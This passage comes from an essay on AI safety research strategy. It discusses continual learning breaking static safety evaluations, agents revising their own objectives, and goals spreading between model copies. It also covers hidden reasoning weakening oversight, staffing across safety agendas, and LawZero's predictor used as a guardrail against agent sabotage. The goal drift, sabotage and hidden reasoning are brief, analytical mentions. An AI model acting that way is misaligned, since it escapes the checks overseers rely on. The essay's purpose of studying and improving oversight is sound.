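A likely next step is *continual learning*, in which a model keeps changing its weights while people use it. Chan (2025) warned in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, static base model. In the slides for the talk, *CoLLAS 2025 keynote*, Chan lists benefits of continual learning, including adapting to each user and avoiding retraining from scratch, and suggests that a lack of suitable safety methods could delay deployment.

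Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the problem with an imaginary assistant called CodeBot. Before release, CodeBot passes its safety tests because it refuses to write malware and shows limited ability to exploit known security flaws. Over the next six months, it learns from security researchers with legitimate reasons to discuss such flaws and becomes better at exploiting them, though nobody intended this or has tested the new version. If 10,000 customers each had a copy that learned separately, there would soon be 10,000 different models to test.

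Continual learning might change a system's goals as well as its abilities. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) describes three ways this could happen. Developers could lose control over how a model generalises from what it learns, an agent could revise its objectives by reasoning about them, and goals could spread between copies through shared memory or further training. Safety training currently has a "last-mover advantage", which continual learning would remove because later lessons could undo what the developer taught.

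Composed systems would have these problems too. A model that learns during use could retain something from earlier calls, so the lack of memory between calls would no longer protect the chain in the iron review. Drexler's separation between learning and use would also disappear.

Hidden reasoning is a more immediate threat to prosaic methods, and GPT-6 Astra has already made one of them less reliable. A larger change, comparable to the invention of the transformer, is harder to predict. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) estimates its timing with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If the last advance of a given size came T years ago, the chance of another within *t* years is

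*t* / (T + *t*).

Transformers date from 2017, making them nine years old in 2026, so the chance of a comparable advance within the next three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. The chance of an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, is about 25 percent within five years. In the February 2026 survey, the median respondent gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2033. By the same rule, the chance of a transformer-sized advance by then is 7/16, or 44 percent.

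These figures are rough, because each comes from a single interval. According to the essay, advances should come faster than the rule implies, since the number of researchers is growing and AI will help them. The essay also argues that companies have little reason to risk a new approach while language models keep improving. A new advance needn't make older safety research useless, as transformers are still neural networks. But the change could spread quickly. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. They now have enough computing power to train a promising new design at full size almost immediately, so safety researchers might have much less time to adapt their tools.

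### Where researchers work now

Most safety research assumes that future AI systems will resemble current ones. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates the number of full-time-equivalent staff working on each agenda. The last column gives each agenda's main assumption.

| Agenda | Estimated staff | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment: adjusting language models by judging their outputs | More than 500 | Language models may scale to AGI, and progress stays fairly smooth |
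| Reverse engineering the computations inside models | 100 to 200 | Networks that researchers can take apart with methods like today's |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10 to 100 | Usable formal models and specifications |
| Scientist AI: predictors without goals | 1 to 10 | Predictors that are useful without being agents |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 to 5 | AI that learns in some of the ways brains do |

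The estimates are rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and the top of the range for guaranteed safe AI is ten times the bottom. But the imbalance is far too large to be explained by counting errors. According to the review, safety staff also make up less than 5 percent of the total at each of five large AI companies, so even the best-staffed agenda is small compared with the effort to make models more capable.

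Conference papers show a similar pattern. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026, and counted 2,328 as AI safety papers. Of these, 28 percent were about interpretability, 20 percent about alignment training and 7 percent about scalable oversight. Only about 1 percent were about agent foundations, the search for theories that would hold for any kind of advanced agent. The count excludes blog posts and reports, where most of the proposals for composed systems appeared.

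Experts tend to prioritize research whose results would carry over to new architectures. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety and security research. Several of the most promising areas involved early warning and monitoring, including tests for dangerous abilities and better oversight of agents. A test of whether a system can help make a biological weapon is useful whatever the system's design, although a system that keeps learning would need to be retested.

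Concentrating on current systems is reasonable to a degree, because they could cause harm soonest. But one agenda has more than 500 people and several others have fewer than ten, so a few more people would probably add more to the small agendas than to the large one, provided the small ones can produce something useful before they are complete.

### Five questions for an agenda

The examples suggest five questions for anyone deciding whether to join or fund an agenda:

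1. What must be true about future AI for the agenda to succeed, and how likely is that?
2. Which results would still be useful if it were false?
3. Could the work change which architecture prevails, and would that make people safer?
4. How many people already work on it, and how much must they finish before anyone benefits?
5. What result would show that the agenda is failing, and how soon could it appear?

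Scientist AI is a good test case because it is a current attempt to depart from the dominant architecture. LawZero, a Montréal non-profit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, is developing it. The system is meant to predict and explain without any "preference over how the world unfolds", which LawZero says can be separated from understanding.

As a replacement for trained agents, this looks like a long shot. Gwern's arguments against tools that only advise apply here too.

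The agenda does much better on the second question. LawZero also plans to use the predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. For example, it could estimate the risk that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and ordinary code could block the action if that risk was too high. The guardrail would be useful even if trained agents prevail. But it would have to understand the agent's plans, which is also the main difficulty for critic models in an open agency.

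LawZero has published a formal argument that the predictor would not develop hidden goals. LawZero acknowledges that the argument depends on assumptions and doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that include the predictor. It is now researching such agents. These agents might make the design more competitive and so influence which architecture prevails, but they would need a separate safety argument.

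Arb Research estimates that few people work on the agenda, although LawZero has raised more than $35 million and could support a larger team. The predictor probably has to be quite capable before it is useful, so the project needs sustained funding more than many small contributions.

LawZero could test its guardrail on recorded runs of trained agents, some of which contain known sabotage, and compare it with an ordinary language model that uses the same amount of computing power. If the guardrail caught no more sabotage than the language model at the same rate of false alarms, the strongest reason to support the agenda in a world of trained agents would be gone.
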